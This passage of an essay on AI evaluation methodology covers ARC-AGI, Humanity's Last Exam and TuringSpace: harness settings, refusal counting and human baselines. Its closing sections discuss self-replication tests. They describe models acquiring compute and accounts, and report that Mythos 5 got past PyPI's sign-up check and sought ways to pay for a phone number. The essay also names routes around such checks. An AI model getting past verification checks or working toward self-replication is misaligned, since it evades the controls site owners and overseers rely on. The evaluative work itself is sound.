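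The second version kept the grids but required longer reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The designers of distorted text had likewise kept software out by making people work harder. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task, and 54% for a system that cost $30 per task. A year later, high scores no longer required a leading model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that scored 87.2% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four graphics processors and no internet access.

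The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that training on similar tasks explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent new grid tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of tasks. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the benchmark assigns these colours to those numbers. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training but, since many of the tasks are public, not how much of its score came from that.

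For the third version, the Foundation changed both the format and the way it shares tasks. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible actions and receives no instructions. Only 25 games are public, while 110 are private and deliberately use different mechanics. Even so, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July. In September, just over five months after the redesign, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

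The Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Most people might find such tasks hard too, and then the benchmark would no longer resemble a CAPTCHA.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was hard for both people and machines from the start. Specialists in over a hundred subjects wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models had failed. Partly because of this selection, those models scored under 10% at launch. No one person could answer more than a small share of the questions, so the exam has no human baseline comparable to ARC-AGI's. Its questions are reverse shibboleths, because a visitor who correctly answered several chosen at random would more likely be a machine than a person.

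Test designers who select questions that models get wrong also tend to collect questions whose official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An ARC-AGI task is much easier to check, because anyone who finds the rule can see that it fits the examples.

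### Publish the settings with the score

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each new state of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

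| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapter. Someone who saw only the 17.5% score would have badly underestimated a model that could finish nearly every game. Raising effort alone also more than doubled Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on *TuringSpace*.

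OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the Foundation's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support the objection. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

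The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. On the Foundation's results page, which appears to list the adapter scores, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, but the adapter results are a better measure of what a paying customer could get from the model, so someone assessing danger should give them more weight.

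However, some of the skill in a custom harness comes from the people who wrote it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had worked on three of the public games. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the full public set, but the public games are easier, and any designer can study them. The Foundation leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard, and it shows why with a program that scores 100% by replaying people's moves. A useful report therefore names the harness, the people who wrote it, the tasks they had seen and the effort setting.

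### Say how many successes count

GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of the individual puzzles in *TuringSpace*, but it solved all three versions of a task only 58.4% of the time. These figures support different claims. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 0.8% chance of three successes in a row and an 89% chance of at least one in ten attempts. A customer who wants to delegate a task needs to know how likely the model is to succeed repeatedly, while a site facing an attacker who can keep trying needs to know how likely it is to succeed at least once.

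Human scores have the same ambiguity. ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version of its benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The Foundation had given each game to ten people and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. If each person had an independent 40% chance of finishing a game, it would meet that requirement about 95% of the time. The 100% therefore means that some people can finish any given game, not that the average person would score 100%.

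This hardly mattered when models scored below 1%, but it matters now that they have caught up. The Foundation bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra beats people on a different measure, the number of actions. At maximum effort with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. That median excludes players who did not complete the level.

Evaluators should also state how many answers a player can submit. *TuringSpace* counts only one. Ding and colleagues found that in 55% of the failures they studied in three freely available models, the model submitted an answer while still unsure, expecting feedback and another try. Telling the models clearly that their first answer was final might have helped some of them do better.

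### Give people and models comparable budgets

In the third version of ARC-AGI, people had at most 30 minutes per game but no limit on actions. Models had no comparable time limit, but the Foundation stopped them once they had taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took, with a cap on the score for models that beat the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%.

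The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that stopping models at that point makes a negligible difference. This is true for the level itself, but players must complete the levels in order, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score. If stopping the model also ends the game, a model that needs six times the baseline on the first level loses the other fourteen fifteenths, even if it has learned enough to play the rest perfectly.

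GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Participants received about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it, so the model cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who finished. That ratio will probably change quickly as prices fall, which is a good reason to publish the cost with the score.

Limiting a model's reasoning effort is a poor substitute for limiting its cost. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly twice as much at medium effort as at maximum, and scored much lower. This may be because a model that reasons less wastes more moves, and each move costs money.

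### Count refusals separately

A model that declines to solve a CAPTCHA may still be able to solve it. Ding and colleagues added a sentence to authorise the models, but Gemini 4 Argon still repeatedly refused to answer in five of its 375 attempts. They counted those attempts as failures, which gives a success rate of 57.9%. Leaving those attempts out gives 58.6%, so refusals barely affected this result.

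Refusals can greatly affect a result, as they did for hCaptcha's score in Roundtable's comparison of bot detectors. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting passes, failures and refusals separately, with and without a sentence telling the model that the test is authorised. The results with the sentence are a better estimate of what the model can do. The results without it show what the model does when someone simply asks, which also matters to a site's owner. But an attacker may find another way to get the model to cooperate, so a high refusal rate is weaker protection than a lack of ability.

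### Test on kinds of task that training left out

Withholding the test questions is not enough, because a program that generates benchmark tasks can also generate training data. The small model that Ding and colleagues trained this way gained 31.5 percentage points on new puzzles from the same programs. On benchmarks with other kinds of task, it gained 6.1 points on questions about imagining shapes rotated or folded, and 19.8 points on pointing to objects and free space in photographs. These smaller gains are evidence of broader spatial ability, but someone who saw only the 31.5 points would overestimate that ability.

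The Foundation's tests of outside harnesses, which involved no training, support the same point. Two of the harnesses solved all three public games then available, and the one from Duke used about as many actions as people did. When the Foundation tried such harnesses on games their designers had not seen, the harnesses did very well on some and scored zero on others.

Designers can keep both the generator and some whole types of task private, and report scores on familiar and unfamiliar types separately. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for mistakes, and designers may be wrong about how different their private tasks are. As one safeguard, the Foundation tested whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than separate solutions to each. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

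### Record the process when the claim is about how

A final score is enough to support a claim that a model can solve a task, but it doesn't show how the model solved it. On 13 of the short psychological tasks that Rmus and colleagues used, people and agents got similar scores but left clearly different process traces.

ARC-AGI-3 records every action, so researchers can replay a game move by move. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored below 1%. In games played by another model, GPT-6 Astra, the Foundation found notes written in a compact code the model had invented. They recorded details such as the turn number, the player's position and the order of planned moves. The Foundation concludes that the model turns an unfamiliar game into a small set of logical rules.

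The notes support this conclusion, but they appear to come from the standard harness, in which the model retains only what it writes down. With the adapter, it also carries over reasoning that the Foundation cannot see. So there is clearer evidence about how the model plays in the set-up where it scored 62.7% than in the one where it scored 99.9%. OpenAI could provide the missing evidence by giving evaluators access to the hidden reasoning.

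A model can also learn to produce the expected trace, but the human-like habits that Rmus and colleagues trained into their models mostly did not carry over to other tasks. Before claiming that a model works as people do, evaluators should therefore also check its traces on tasks it was not trained on.

### Who the humans in a human baseline are

A human baseline is useful only if it comes from people working without help. Suppose people score 60% on a test and a chatbot scores 95%. If 1% of paid participants let the chatbot answer, the measured human score rises to 60.4%, a change nobody would notice. If 40% do, it rises to 74%. Estimates of AI use among online participants span about that range, from 1% of submissions on Prolific, based on workers' own ChatGPT histories, to roughly 40% of respondents on MTurk.

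Contamination can also lower the apparent human score. On a picture puzzle that people solve 94% of the time and a model solves 74% of the time, the same 40% contamination would lower it to 86%. In both cases the measured gap shrinks, so contamination tends to make models look more like people than they are.

Human-labelled data can also repeat the mistakes of the model being tested, if labellers copy its answers. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and labellers copy its answers for a random tenth of them and label the rest correctly. The model then scores 82%, while a rival that makes no mistakes scores only 98%. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model on a summarising task.

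Supervision largely solves the problem but is expensive. For the third version of ARC-AGI, the Foundation ran sessions three days a week at a test centre in San Francisco and recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts. It paid them $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus bonuses. That is roughly five times the cost of 90 minutes at the rate Jones and Bergen paid Prolific workers, which comes to about $25. If each person came once, the payments totalled between $56,000 and $83,000, before the cost of rooms and staff.

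Supervised people can still be poor subjects. Some participants rushed through the games, giving up on hard ones to try more of the easy ones, apparently because they misunderstood the $5 bonus. The Foundation reasonably excluded their sessions because they were not really trying. But this raises the human score, and a model's sessions are not excluded when it gives up easily.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many comparisons between people and AI. Their checklist covers how researchers design a baseline, recruit and test the participants, and report the results. Readers can allow for a possible bias in the human score on *TuringSpace*, for instance, only because Ding and colleagues disclose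 who the three players were. Supervised players whom the researchers did not know would have provided better evidence, especially if there had been thirty of them instead of three.

Human baselines are expensive, and some tests don't need one. If a model is asked to find a flaw in a program, evaluators can check whether the flaw is real without measuring how many people would have found it. A baseline is essential for claims that a model has matched people, or that a puzzle will stop models without stopping people.

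### Account creation as a measure of autonomy

Most benchmarks for agents leave out screening tests. Song and colleagues note that researchers often remove pages with CAPTCHAs or treat the CAPTCHAs as incidental obstacles. Leaving them out is practical, because real checks change without notice, which makes results hard to repeat, and solving them may break a site's rules. But an agent that can fill in every form on a benchmark may get stuck at the first real sign-up page, so its score overstates how much it could do alone.

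Some safety evaluations include such obstacles because they test whether a model could operate without human help. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests abilities that a model would need to copy itself and keep running. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover how a model might obtain money and computing power, copy its own files, install itself elsewhere and stay there. Some tasks involve opening accounts and passing identity checks.

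The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. It could rent computers from cloud companies, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now nearly two years old and far behind the best models, so that conclusion doesn't carry over to current ones.

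Evaluators also need to choose the measure of success carefully. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That may be enough to get a single account. Replication, though, requires several steps in succession. If five independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all five succeed only about 33% of the time. A failed attempt may also alert somebody.

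Passing a screening test shows that a model can get through one obstacle under experimental conditions. It doesn't show that the model would try to do so without being told to, or that it could do anything harmful afterwards. It also reveals little about how much the model would help a criminal, who can already buy CAPTCHA solutions for a fraction of a cent each.

A failure is even harder to interpret. The model may have refused, had too little time or worked in a poor harness, and a later model may pass. A model that fails the test may also get around it by borrowing an account or hiring a person. Mythos 5's first attempts on PyPI's sign-up page failed, but it eventually registered. An evaluator who had stopped watching after those first failures might have recorded that the check worked.

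For a model acting alone, money may be a more important obstacle than the puzzle. Mythos 5 looked for a way to pay for a phone number and found none. With a few dollars and a means of payment, it could have paid for the steps it couldn't do itself. An evaluation of autonomy should therefore test both whether a model can pass the check and whether it can obtain and spend money, and report the results separately.
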